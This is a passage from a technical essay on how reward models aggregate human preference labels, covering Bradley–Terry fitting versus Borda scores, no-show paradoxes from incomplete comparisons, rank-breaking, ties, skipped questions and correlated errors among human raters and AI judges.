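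$$\sum_{b \ne a} n_{ab} \;=\; n \sum_{b \ne a} \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

The left side is the Borda score of a, counted pair by pair, and the right side is the number of wins the model predicts for a.

If two responses a and d have fitted scores r_a > r_d, the model predicts that a is more likely than d to beat any third response, and more likely than not to beat d. So a has more predicted wins, and therefore a higher Borda score. The converse follows by the same reasoning, so fitted scores and Borda scores rank the responses identically. Choosing the response with the highest fitted score therefore satisfies participation, because Borda does. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same derivation.

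A best fit may not exist. For example, if every rater puts A first, the likelihood keeps rising as A's score goes to infinity. *Distributional Preference Learning* therefore adds a penalty on the squares of the scores and proves that the order still matches Borda. The argument still holds because the penalty adds a term to the right side that also grows with r_a.

The toast example, before and after the two ABC raters join, gives these fitted scores, shifted so that they sum to zero:

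| Toast | Borda, 23 raters | Fitted score | Borda, 25 raters | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −0.17 | 24 | −0.05 |
| B | 24 | 0.06 | 26 | 0.05 |
| C | 25 | 0.12 | 25 | 0.00 |

The fitted rewards keep the order of the Borda scores but not their proportions. *Aggregation* claims that direct preference optimisation raises the probability of responses in proportion to their Borda scores, but its derivation doesn't support this. With 23 raters, C's Borda score is 1.25 times A's, while the fitted gap between them corresponds to odds of about 1.34. The size of the drift penalty also changes how those odds affect the policy.

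The balanced case is also rare in practice. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the equivalence for public leaderboards, where people vote between pairs of AI models, but only when every pair gets the same number of votes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) says that in reward modelling, a response is typically compared with another only once.

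### What holds for any summed loss

The two inequalities do not need balanced data. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) defines a broad family of rules that output whichever reward function minimises a total loss over the voters' comparisons. Bradley–Terry fitting belongs to the family, with minus the log-likelihood as the loss. Take cᵢ to be the loss on rater i's labels and w to be the fitted model, and the inequality becomes a guarantee:

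*If training finds the exact minimum of a summed loss, the total loss on a new rater's labels is no higher when the training data include her labels than when they leave them out.*

This result doesn't seem to appear in the published work on reward models, but it follows directly from the proof above. It holds for incomplete ballots and for any network architecture. It also holds when each ranking's loss is divided by its number of pairs, as in InstructGPT, because that weight doesn't depend on who else takes part.

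This is weaker than participation. A model can fit a rater's labels better overall and still put a worse response on top, even if every rater compares every pair. In a made-up example, a reward model has a single parameter θ and scores a toast as θ times its length in words. The toasts are A with 10 words, B with 20, C with 90 and D with 100. D scores highest if θ is positive, and A scores highest if θ is negative.

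At the best fit, the sign of θ depends on whether the winners of the comparisons are longer or shorter than the losers in total. In a ranking of four, the first toast wins three comparisons, the second wins two and loses one, and so on, so a ballot's net contribution is

$$3x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 3x_4$$

where x₁ is the length of the toast in first place. Five raters report ADCB. Each contributes 30 + 100 − 90 − 60 = −20, which makes −100 in all, so θ is negative and A comes out on top.

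A sixth rater has the order CADB. Her ballot contributes 270 + 10 − 100 − 60 = +120, which brings the total to +20. θ turns positive, and D ranks first. She ranks A second and D third, so she would have done better by not voting. The loss on her six comparisons still falls from about 4.26 to 4.14, as the guarantee requires. Her strong support for C over B pulled θ upwards, and with one parameter the model could not raise C without raising D even more.

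All six raters prefer A to D, so the fitted model also contradicts a unanimous preference. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Ge and colleagues showing that reward fitting can violate unanimity when the model has a restricted form. Under Borda, A would win these six ballots with 17 points to D's 11.

A one-parameter model is an extreme case. A large language model can distinguish responses far more finely, but it also scores every response with the same parameters, so a label on one pair can change the scores of others. Whether a real reward model is flexible enough to avoid this failure is an empirical question.

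### From a rater's loss to her interests

The guarantee covers the sum of a rater's losses, so the fit can get worse on one prompt if it improves enough on the others. Her labels also record which response she preferred, but not how much it mattered to her. *Distributional Preference Learning* describes an imaginary college-admissions assistant trained on feedback from mostly well-off customers, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If a poorer student joined the raters, the model might fit her taste in tone and length better but score information about the grant lower than before. Her total loss could fall even though she is worse off.

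It also covers only the labels she gave. A model flexible enough to memorise them can bring her loss close to zero without learning anything that helps on new prompts. This is a practical worry, since *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lists overfitting among the reasons reward models remain hard to train reliably.

Reinforcement learning then exaggerates small differences. Kim and colleagues consider two responses with almost equal support. Without a drift penalty, the trained policy always produces the slightly more popular one, and a tiny change in the raters can switch it to the other. In the word-count example, A led D by about 0.14 points before the sixth rater joined, and D led A by about 0.02 points afterwards. A developer who always took the highest-scoring toast would go from 10 words to 100, whereas with a strong drift penalty the policy would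 barely change.

A technical detail of the loss can break the inequality itself. In practice, as Lambert describes it, developers maximise the average log-likelihood. Averaging alone is harmless, because dividing a sum by the number of comparisons doesn't change where its minimum lies. It matters once the developer adds a penalty R of fixed strength λ, such as one that keeps the parameters small. If each rater supplies one comparison, the two inequalities then add up to

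$$c_i(w') + \lambda R(w') \;\le\; c_i(w) + \lambda R(w)$$

When the developer averages the raters' losses and adds a penalty, joining can raise a rater's loss on her own label, though it cannot raise that loss plus a share of the penalty. Suppose one rater compares two toasts that differ by ten words and picks the longer. The developer minimises the average loss plus 13θ², where θ is the reward per extra word, which gives θ ≈ 0.102. A second rater compares two toasts that differ by one word and also picks the longer. Her label adds little upward pressure on θ because the toasts are so close in length, and averaging halves the weight on the first rater's label, so θ falls to about 0.072. The loss on her own label rises from 0.643 to 0.658. If the developer had summed the losses and left the penalty unchanged, θ would have risen and her loss would have fallen. In the balanced case with free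 scores, averaging still preserves participation for the winner, because the penalised fit follows the Borda order.

The last condition is that training must reach the minimum of the loss. Neural network training rarely does, because developers stop early to avoid overfitting and the loss has many local minima. If the training runs with and without the new rater each end slightly above their minimum, the new rater's loss can rise by as much as the two gaps combined. These gaps are in the total loss, so they are large compared with the loss on one person's labels.

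HelpSteer3-Preference has roughly 40,000 pairs, so a shortfall of 0.001 per pair adds up to about 40. An annotator who judged 32 pairs would have a total loss of only about 22 if the model guessed at random, so with a shortfall of 40 the guarantee hardly constrains what happens to her. Annotators who together supplied half of the pairs would have a total loss of about 14,000 under random guessing, so the same shortfall would leave the guarantee for the group almost intact.

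## What happens when raters compare only some of the responses?

A complete Borda ballot cannot hurt the rater who casts it, but raters in AI training seldom rank every response. They compare only the responses the developer shows them, and an honest answer can raise one response above another that the rater prefers but was not asked about. Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting therefore has a no-show effect when comparisons are missing, even if every response has its own freely adjustable score.

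### One question too few

The following example is invented, and the published work on reward models doesn't seem to contain one like it. Forty-nine raters have each compared one pair of toasts. A beat C by 19 to 14 and B beat C by 9 to 7, but nobody compared A with B. When a response has met only one opponent and each has won at least once, the best fit reproduces the odds between them exactly, as Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia prove in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020). With C's score fixed at zero, this gives

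$$r_A = \ln\frac{19}{14} \approx 0.305, \qquad r_B = \ln\frac{9}{7} \approx 0.251$$

and A comes out on top.

A fiftieth rater now joins, whose order is ABC. The developer asks her only about B and C, and she truthfully picks B. B's record improves to 10 to 7, its score rises to ln(10/7), or about 0.357, and it overtakes her favourite. If she had stayed away, A would have won. The result depends on which questions she gets:

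| Pairs she answers | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.25 | A |
| B–C | 0.31 | 0.36 | B |
| A–C | 0.36 | 0.25 | A |
| A–B | 0.36 | 0.14 | A |
| A–C and B–C | 0.36 | 0.36 | tie |
| All three | 0.41 | 0.25 | A |

The guarantee for summed losses still holds. The loss on her one label falls from 0.575 to 0.531, but that label doesn't mention A.

All 50 raters could even prefer A to B. Every answer in the data fits one of the orders ABC, ACB and CAB, which all put A above B. B wins only because the raters who happened to judge B against C were slightly harder on C than those who judged A against C.

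A rater can also get a worse result by voting for her favourite. Suppose B has beaten A by 10 to 7, C has beaten A by 9 to 7, and nobody has compared B with C. B leads with a score of 0.357 relative to A, and C is second with 0.251. A rater who ranks A first, B second and C last then picks A over B. Her vote cuts B's score to ln(10/8), or 0.223, so C, her last choice, wins.

### What the fitting guarantees on incomplete data

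Both failures come from the monotonicity of Bradley–Terry fitting. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that an extra win for B over C never lowers B's score relative to any other response and never raises C's. They describe this as "a kind of participation incentive", which is true of the choice between B and C. But a vote for B over C also raises B relative to A. On a complete ballot, the rater's answers about A make up for this.

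The theorem assumes that each response has its own score and that the data determine those scores uniquely, up to a constant. A finite best fit exists only if any two responses linked by comparisons, directly or through other responses, have a chain of wins from each to the other. The fit is unique only if comparisons link all the responses into one group.

Fitting also satisfies a version of Pareto efficiency, the principle that the result should respect unanimous preferences. If A has beaten B more often than it has lost to B, and has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other response, then A's score is at least as high as B's. This condition can hold only if raters have compared A with B and each of them with every other response, so the guarantee does not apply in the 50-rater example.

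Two other axioms fail. One requires the fitted order to follow the majorities whenever they form a consistent ranking. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 10 to 1, so the majority order is ABC. The fitted scores are 0 for A, 0.316 for B and −1.256 for C, which puts B first because its heavy win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. When they sampled win rates for three responses at random and kept only the cases with consistent majorities, Bradley–Terry fitting broke the axiom in 16.6% of them.

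The other failure concerns reinforcement, which they call separability. Suppose two suppliers each find that A beats C by 6 to 4. The first also finds that C beats B by 100 to 1, and the second that B beats A by 100 to 1. Each data set puts A about 0.41 points above C, but in the merged data C leads A by about 3.9 points. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this sensible, since the merged data contain strong evidence for the order CBA and only weak evidence for A over C. The reversal depends on the comparisons missing from each data set. If each supplier had collected equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, the fit would have followed Borda, and merging could not have reversed an order they agreed on.

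All of these results assume that each response's score can be set independently of the others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that Bradley–Terry fitting fails even basic axioms when scores must be computed from features that responses share.

### An answer that carries over to other prompts

Reward models depend heavily on features that responses share, such as tone or length, because their data are sparse. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) contrast these data with a public leaderboard that used 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 models, more than 26,000 per model. A reward-model data set often has only about half as many comparisons as responses. If each response appears in a single comparison, the data consist of isolated pairs with one winner each, and scores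 fitted separately to each response would have no finite best fit. The model must therefore generalise from shared features to score responses sensibly. Comparisons across prompts could link some of the pairs, and Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in the usual practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt.

Generalisation can also make a rater's honest answer work against them. In another made-up example, the reward model scores a response as w₁ times its warmth plus w₂ times its flattery, and an equal penalty on both weights keeps them small. The training prompts all ask for toasts. In every pair, one toast has one more unit each of warmth and flattery than the other, a difference of (1, 1). The existing raters split evenly, which leaves both weights at zero.

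A new rater values warmth at 3 and flattery at −1. The warmer, more flattering toast is worth 3 − 1 = 2 more to her, so she truthfully picks it. Her answer pushes w₁ + w₂ up but doesn't show how to divide the increase between the two weights. The symmetric penalty is smallest when the split is equal, so the weights become (t, t) for some positive t. The model now also rewards a reply that is more flattering but no warmer, a difference of (0, 1), which she dislikes. When a user asks for comments on a business plan, it favours the more flattering of two equally warm replies.

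More answers of the same kind would not correct this, because weights of (1, 1) and (3, −1) both predict a gap of 2 on every training pair and so fit the data equally well. If the developer also asked her to compare two toasts that differed only in flattery, her answer would make w₂ negative.

Whether she loses overall depends on the choices the policy faces after deployment. Suppose that each is a choice between two responses that the original model was equally likely to give. Let n₁₁ be the number of choices where one response has a unit more of both features, n₁₀ the number where it has only more warmth, and n₀₁ the number where it has only more flattery. Without her label, the policy picks at random. If training then makes it always choose the higher-scoring response, the chance of that response rises from a half to one. She gains 1 on average from each choice of the first kind and 1.5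 from each warmth-only choice, and loses 0.5 on each flattery-only choice. Taking part leaves her worse off if

$$n_{01} > k\,n_{11} + 3\,n_{10}, \qquad k = 2$$

With a penalty on drift from the original model, k lies between 2 and 4. When the penalty is strong, k is close to 4 because the policy responds roughly in proportion to the score gap, which is twice as large when the responses differ in both features. So if warmth never varies on its own, she loses when flattery-only choices are more than two to four times as common as choices like those in training. This is more likely when the training prompts are narrow and the model is used for a wide range of tasks, but no study seems to have measured how often it happens with real raters.

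### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Asking raters for rankings fills many gaps at once, because each ranking can be split into pairs. This step, called rank-breaking, is still in use, and *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) bases its method for full rankings on it. But if every pair counts equally, a rater who ranks nine responses (36 pairs) has six times the weight of one who ranks four (six pairs).

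The pairs from one ranking are also not independent, because a rater who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 ways, about the number of possible outcomes from 18 or 19 separate yes-or-no questions, yet the data set records each ranking as 36 comparisons.

This dependence caused the overfitting that led the InstructGPT team to keep each ranking's pairs together in 2022. When the pairs were shuffled, a response from a nine-way ranking could appear in eight separate updates in one pass through the data. The team also divided each ranking's loss by its number of pairs, so a pair from a rater who ranked nine responses counted one-sixth as much as a pair from a rater who ranked four.

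Apart from overfitting, treating dependent pairs as independent might bias the scores. An estimator is consistent if it converges on the true scores as the data grow, assuming its model is correct. The usual model for rankings is Plackett–Luce, in which a rater picks her first choice with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's score, then picks her second the same way from the rest, and so on. With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

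Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues showed in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that using every pair from complete rankings is consistent under Plackett–Luce. Using only neighbouring pairs (first against second, second against third) is inconsistent unless all the responses are equally good. Suppose that A, B and C have strengths e^r of 4, 2 and 1. A should beat C by 4 to 1, but in the rankings where they are neighbours, A is ahead only 2.75 times as often as C. The method ignores A's win over C in the order ABC, because B separates them, and so discards much of the evidence for A.

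*Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) identifies exactly which selections of pairs are consistent under Plackett–Luce. If the developer compares the response in some position with any response below it, she must compare it with all of those below. For example, she can compare first place with everything else, or second place with everything lower. If the randomness in raters' judgements follows a normal distribution instead, only the full set of pairs is consistent.

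Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, warn that extracting every available pair from partial rankings and weighting them all equally can leave an error that no amount of data removes. Their remedy uses separators, responses that split all the others into a better group and a worse group. It keeps only the pairs in which a separator beats a response below it, and all the pairs from one separator must carry the same weight. Suppose a rater puts A above B and D, B above C, both C and D above E, and E above F. Her ballot implies 13 pairs. Only A and E are separators with something below them, so the method keeps A's five wins and E's win over F and discards the other seven pairs.

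These theorems show how to recover scores that all the raters share, but not what is fair to raters who disagree. A consistent method can still have a no-show effect in any finite data set.

### Ballots that stop early, ties and missing pairs

A rater may rank her two favourites and stop. Suppose that she lists A, then B, out of five responses. The developer has to decide what her silence about C, D and E means, and Borda points can follow at least three readings:

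| Reading of the unranked responses | A | B | C, D and E, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| She ranks them below B | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| The same, but they share the points left over | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| She has no recorded view of them | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two readings give a reward model seven pairs, with A beating four responses and B beating three, while the last gives it one. Under Plackett–Luce, treating the unranked responses as lower is consistent if the rater really has listed her top choices.

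She cannot lose by voting in that case either. Under all three readings, no response gets more points than one she likes better, so the argument for Borda carries over. But if the developer never showed her A, voting can do her real harm under the first reading. A rater with the order ABC who sees only B and C would give two points to B, one to C and none to A, her favourite. Ignoring the unseen response is less harmful, though B still gains a point on A.

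Some systems record only the winner. A choice from nine responses then implies eight pairwise comparisons, which are not independent either. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) makes this point about any choice among three or more options. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that learning a full ranking from winners alone is intrinsically harder. The difficulty depends on how often the least successful response wins, because there is little evidence for ranking a response among the losers if it almost never wins.

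The Kemeny rule can use incomplete ballots because it needs only the share of raters who prefer each response in a pair. *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings* (George and Dimitrakakis, 2023) calculates each share from the raters who compared that pair, so a rater's answer counts for more on a pair that few others have judged. The guarantee that voting will not move the final ranking further from the rater's own then holds only if each pair on which the two rankings disagree is weighted by how much her answer counts there.

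A pair that nobody has judged needs a default value, and even a neutral one can change the result. George and Dimitrakakis consider a cycle in which two-thirds of voters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, with a tie-break that selects ABC. If the developer never asks about B and C and enters one-half for each side, the ranking becomes CAB, which flips two of the three pairs and moves C from last place to first. George and Dimitrakakis say the ranking reverses completely to CBA, but CBA has a higher disagreement score (3/2) than CAB (7/6).

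Developers often discard ties, according to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024). For Llama 3, Meta's annotators marked preferences at four levels of strength, but the training treated the top two levels as identical and ignored the rest. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proposes counting a tie as half a win for each response. Suppose that 30 raters prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 call it a tie. A leads by ln(30/10), or 1.10 points, if the ties are discarded, and by ln(60/40), or 0.41, if they count as half-wins.

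Counting "same" as half a win assumes that the average label equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. If 80% prefer it, the labels could be 60% "better" and 40% "same", which average 0.8. But if everyone with a slight preference answers "same", the average is too close to one-half. Liu and colleagues found that replacing some ordinary comparisons with tied ones improved the reward model, so discarding ties seems to waste information.

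Counting a tie as half a win for each response can also hurt the rater who reports it. Suppose she likes A and B equally and C less, and A narrowly leads C while B is far behind. Her tie between A and B pulls A's score down towards B's, so C may win. If the developer discards ties, her answer has no effect.

### Missing by chance or because of an opinion

Raters also skip questions. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, had instructions to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. Standard training drops skipped comparisons, which amounts to assuming that raters who skipped would have answered like those who didn't.

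If 100 raters again split 60 to 40 in favour of A, the fitted gap is 0.41. When half of each group skips at random, the count is 30 to 20 and the gap stays the same. If only B's supporters skip, and half of them do so, the count is 60 to 20 and the gap rises to 1.10. Random skipping makes the estimate noisier, which more data will fix. When people skip because of their opinion, the bias remains however many raters the developer hires. The recorded answers can't reveal this bias, because 80 raters who all answered could also produce a count of 60 to 20. A log of who saw each question would at least show how many skipped, but it would miss people who never became raters.

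Khetan and Oh avoid this problem by assuming that the developer fixes in advance which parts of a ranking to ask for, so the rater's preferences determine only which response goes in each position. They leave to future work the case where her preferences also affect which parts she provides. Yet raters may have a reason to let their preferences decide which questions they answer. In the 50-rater example, the last rater does better by skipping the question about B and C, but she would want to answer it if her order were BAC. To act on this, raters would need to understand the incentive and know the running scores, which developers have little reason to show them.

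Missing comparisons can change the winner even when they are missing for reasons unrelated to raters' opinions. Suppose three raters rank the responses ABC, two ACB, four BCA and one CAB. A beats B by 6 to 4, B beats C by 7 to 3, and A and C split 5 to 5. If everyone judges all three pairs, A and B tie for first place. If the developer asks only about A–B and B–C, A wins. If she asks only about A–C and B–C, B wins by 0.85 points. Hiring more raters with the same mix of opinions would not change any of these results. All three designs would converge on the same scores if the raters fit the Bradley–Terry model, but these raters don't, so the winner depends on which pairs the developer asks about.

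## What happens when raters' judgements are not independent?

A Bradley–Terry fit adds one term for every comparison, which treats the raters' judgements as independent. Raters who share a guideline, a background or a chatbot tend to make the same mistakes, so the sum overstates how much evidence they provide. The participation guarantee for summed losses still holds, because the two inequalities used to prove it don't involve probabilities. But if a developer corrects for the dependence with an aggregator that makes the best statistical use of the votes, a no-show effect can occur even with only two responses, where simple majority voting has none.

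### Mistakes and differences in values

When two raters choose different toasts, one may have misjudged which is better, or they may want different things from a toast. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, describe two views of voting that match these explanations. In the first, votes are noisy estimates of a correct answer and the goal of aggregation is to infer it, while in the second, preferences are personal, so there is no correct answer and the goal is a good compromise.

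Standard reward modelling assumes that there is a correct answer. In a short paper with the same title as the study by Ge and colleagues, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Micha (2025) objects that people can legitimately disagree about how an AI should behave because they hold different values. There is a correct answer to whether a piece of code runs, but there may not be one to which reply to a question about abortion is best. Many prompts fall between these two cases.

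Where there is a correct answer θ, independence doesn't mean that raters agree only by chance, since good raters agree often because they are right. It means that once θ is fixed, one rater's mistake says nothing about another's. The probability of all the ballots v₁, …, vₙ is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(v_1,\dots,v_n \mid \theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(v_i \mid \theta)$$

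Maximum likelihood, which picks the θ that makes the ballots most probable, is therefore an additive rule in which ballot i adds log P(vᵢ | θ) to the score of θ. A ballot can be a whole ranking, so the formula allows for dependence among its pairwise comparisons.

### Voting rules as estimates of a truth

Conitzer and Sandholm asked which common voting rules are maximum-likelihood estimators when voters make errors independently and all follow the same error pattern. For Borda with three responses, one such pattern has each voter rank the truly best response first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. Each extra Borda point doubles the probability, so the response with the most points is the most likely to be the best.

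They use reinforcement to show that a voting rule can't be a maximum-likelihood estimator. If an answer is the most likely one given one group's ballots and also given another's, it maximises the product of the two probabilities, so it is also the most likely answer for the merged group. A rule fails the test if it reaches the same result in both groups but a different one after they are merged.

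Instant runoff fails this test for winners. Suppose one group has three CAB ballots, four ABC and six BAC. C is eliminated first, and A then beats B by 7 to 6. A second group has the same ballots with B and C swapped, so A wins there too. In the merged group, B and C have nine first places each and A has eight, so A is eliminated first.

| Rule | Can estimate the best response | Can estimate the correct ranking |
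|---|---|---|
| Borda, plurality and other scoring rules | yes | yes |
| Instant runoff | no | yes |
| Kemeny | no | yes |
| Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs | no | no |

Conitzer and Sandholm prove the results in every row except Kemeny's. They credit Young with showing that Kemeny estimates a ranking. Kemeny's "no" for winners follows from the earlier 38-ballot example, in which merging two groups changed the Kemeny winner.

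A maximum-likelihood rule can still have a no-show effect. In the 25-rater example, two ABC ballots changed the instant-runoff ranking from BCA to CAB. Under the error pattern that makes instant runoff a maximum-likelihood rule, an ABC ballot is very strong evidence against any ranking with A last. CAB therefore fits those two ballots better than BCA, even though it puts C, the two raters' least favourite response, on top.

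Conitzer and Sandholm show that if raters' judgements need not be independent, every voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimator for some error pattern, so the classification no longer distinguishes between rules. The error pattern only has to give zero probability to any set of ballots on which the rule would get the answer wrong. An aggregator's statistical optimality therefore implies nothing about participation unless we also know what it assumes about how raters' errors depend on one another.

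### Two raters who share mistakes

In this invented example, two raters judge which of two responses, X or Y, is better. Before they vote, each response is equally likely to be better, and the raters' error rates don't depend on which one is.

| | Second rater right | Second rater wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First rater right | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| First rater wrong | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The first rater is right 75% of the time and the second 55%. Both are right 50% of the time, and both are wrong 20% of the time. If the first votes for X and the second doesn't vote, the odds that X is better are 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1. If the second also votes for X, the odds fall to 0.50 to 0.20, or 2.5 to 1. If the second votes for Y instead, the odds rise to 0.25 to 0.05, or 5 to 1.

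If the first rater voted for X, the second rater's agreement is evidence against X, because he agrees with her more often when she is wrong (80% of the time) than when she is right (67%). This could happen if both tend to be swayed by a confident tone, and she sometimes checks the facts while he doesn't. If she voted for Y, his vote for X also lowers the chance that X is better, from 1 in 4 to 1 in 6. A second rater who wants X chosen should therefore abstain, even if he doesn't know how she voted.

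With just these two raters, the aggregator always follows the first, so the second rater's vote never changes the choice. It can change the choice when other evidence opposes the first rater's vote at odds of between 2.5 and 3 to 1. Suppose a third rater, whose errors are independent of theirs, is right 73% of the time and votes for Y, which gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 for Y. If the first rater votes for X, then X wins when the second rater abstains, but Y wins when the second rater also votes for X.

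With the third rater on the panel, the second rater's vote raises the aggregator's chance of picking the better response from 75% to 76.1%. A second rater who only wanted the better response to win would therefore want to take part. He has a reason to stay away if he has a stake in X, or if he cares more about his own judgement than about the aggregator's.

An aggregator that wrongly treated all three raters as independent would give his vote a small positive weight, so a vote for X could only help X. But its accuracy would be 71.9%, lower than if it left him out. The developer has to choose between the more accurate rule and the one that satisfies participation.

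The effect depends on both the difference in the two raters' accuracy and the correlation between their errors, which is about 0.41. If two raters are equally accurate and right more often than not, agreement between them raises the odds that they are correct, unless their errors are identical, in which case the second vote changes nothing.

### A hundred raters who count as nine

Dependence also limits how much a developer learns by hiring more people. If n votes each have variance s² and every two have correlation r, their average has variance (s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The effective sample size is the number of independent votes whose average would be equally precise:

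$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For 100 raters whose judgements have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent raters is 100/10.9, or about 9. Adding more raters never raises this number above 1/r, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is 10.

A correlation of 0.1 is plausible for people, though the evidence is indirect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used three sets of questions about short texts, with 100 human labels per question. Ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations between about 0.08 and 0.16. At those levels, 100 raters would be equivalent to about 6 to 11 independent ones.

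Kohli drew the ten labels at random from each question's pool, so the estimate captures correlation caused by questions that are hard for everyone but misses correlation between particular annotators. It also treats the majority label as correct, so if the instructions misled most annotators in the same way, their shared mistake would count as the right answer. The true correlation could therefore be higher than the estimate.

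### Where shared errors come from

Annotation guidelines can cause raters to make the same errors. For example, guidelines may tell every rater how to trade off length against accuracy, and if that advice is wrong for some kind of prompt, all the raters who follow it will make the same mistake. Recruitment can have a similar effect. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports, citing earlier work, that about half of OpenAI's crowd workers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. This shows that the pool was narrow, but it doesn't measure whether the workers' errors were correlated.

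A few prolific raters can also dominate a data set. Suppose five raters supply 100 comparisons each and another 500 supply one each. If every rater has her own steady leaning, for example towards long answers, the average leaning in the data is only as stable as it would be with about 20 equally active raters. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how much correlation either guidelines or prolific raters cause in preference data.

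Raters may also consult the same AI model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom saw labels suggested by a language model. They adopted the suggestions often enough to move the overall distribution of labels towards the model's. They were no faster, but they felt more confident. The experiment didn't measure the correlation between annotators' errors. Because the researchers supplied the suggestions, it also doesn't show how often raters consult a model on their own.

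Even occasional copying can make a majority vote much less accurate. Suppose 101 raters are each right 70% of the time, independently, so their majority is almost never wrong. Each rater then starts copying the same AI model on a random third of the questions, and the model is right 80% of the time. Each rater's accuracy rises to about 73%. But when the model is wrong, only about 47% of the votes are right on average, so the majority is usually wrong too. The panel's error rate rises from almost zero to about 15%.

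In a simple opinion-leader model, voters have independent private information but may follow one common source. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) relates such models to standard measures of correlation. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters and each voter copies the leader with probability λ, the correlation between any two votes is λ². If raters copy the leader a third of the time, the correlation is 1/9, and 100 raters count as about eight independent ones.

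### AI judges make the same mistakes

When developers replace human raters with several AI judges, the judgements are much more dependent. Kohli tested nine language models from seven model families and found that they counted as only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

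More accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of responses with a known better answer. Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

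| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli, first question set | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Choosing models from different families does not always make their judgements much more independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 across families, in a panel of 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Kohli found hardly any difference, and the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies.

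A panel with a higher effective number is not necessarily more accurate, because the number only describes how precise an average is. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six frontier models, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the majority of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, while the three frontier models with an effective number of 1.4 reached 93.3%.

Ignoring dependence can still lead a developer to the wrong conclusion. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that treated every vote as separate evidence with one that treated each pair of responses as a single observation. In 28% of resampled panels for one category of questions, only the first test found a significant difference. In mathematics, this happened in at most 2%.

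### Raters who talk to one another

*Should social network structure be taken into account in elections?* (Conitzer, 2012) argues that the best rule ignores the network and gives each person one vote, even when voters influence one another. A rater who discusses her answers with many contacts would therefore count as much as any other, although her opinion is partly theirs. In Conitzer's model, the probability of a set of votes has one part for how votes depend on the truth and another for how neighbours influence one another. The second part is the same whichever answer is correct, so it cancels when the aggregator compares the answers.

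*The maximum likelihood approach to voting on social networks* (Conitzer, 2013) gives a model in which this cancellation fails. Each pair of neighbours has one conversation, which favours the correct answer with probability p, and each voter votes for the answer that most of her conversations favour. Suppose 16 people have three neighbours each. Eight of them form two groups of four who talk only to each other, and all eight vote for Y. The other eight form a ring in which each person also talks to the person opposite, and all eight vote for X.

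The vote is tied at eight each. If p is 0.6, Y is slightly more likely to be correct, but if p is 0.9, X is. For all eight people in a group to vote wrongly, at least eight of their twelve conversations must have favoured the wrong answer. When conversations are very reliable, more than eight bad conversations are much less likely than exactly eight. There are nine ways for exactly eight to mislead everyone in the closed groups and seven in the ring, so the closed groups' votes for Y are more likely to be the mistaken ones.

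A voter's position in the network is not enough to determine her weight, which also depends on p. The exact calculation is also intractable in general for large networks. Conitzer presents the model as an illustration, and it leaves out how opinions change over time. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) models repeated influence and derives the accuracy of individual voters and the correlation between them once the process has settled.

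### One person with several accounts

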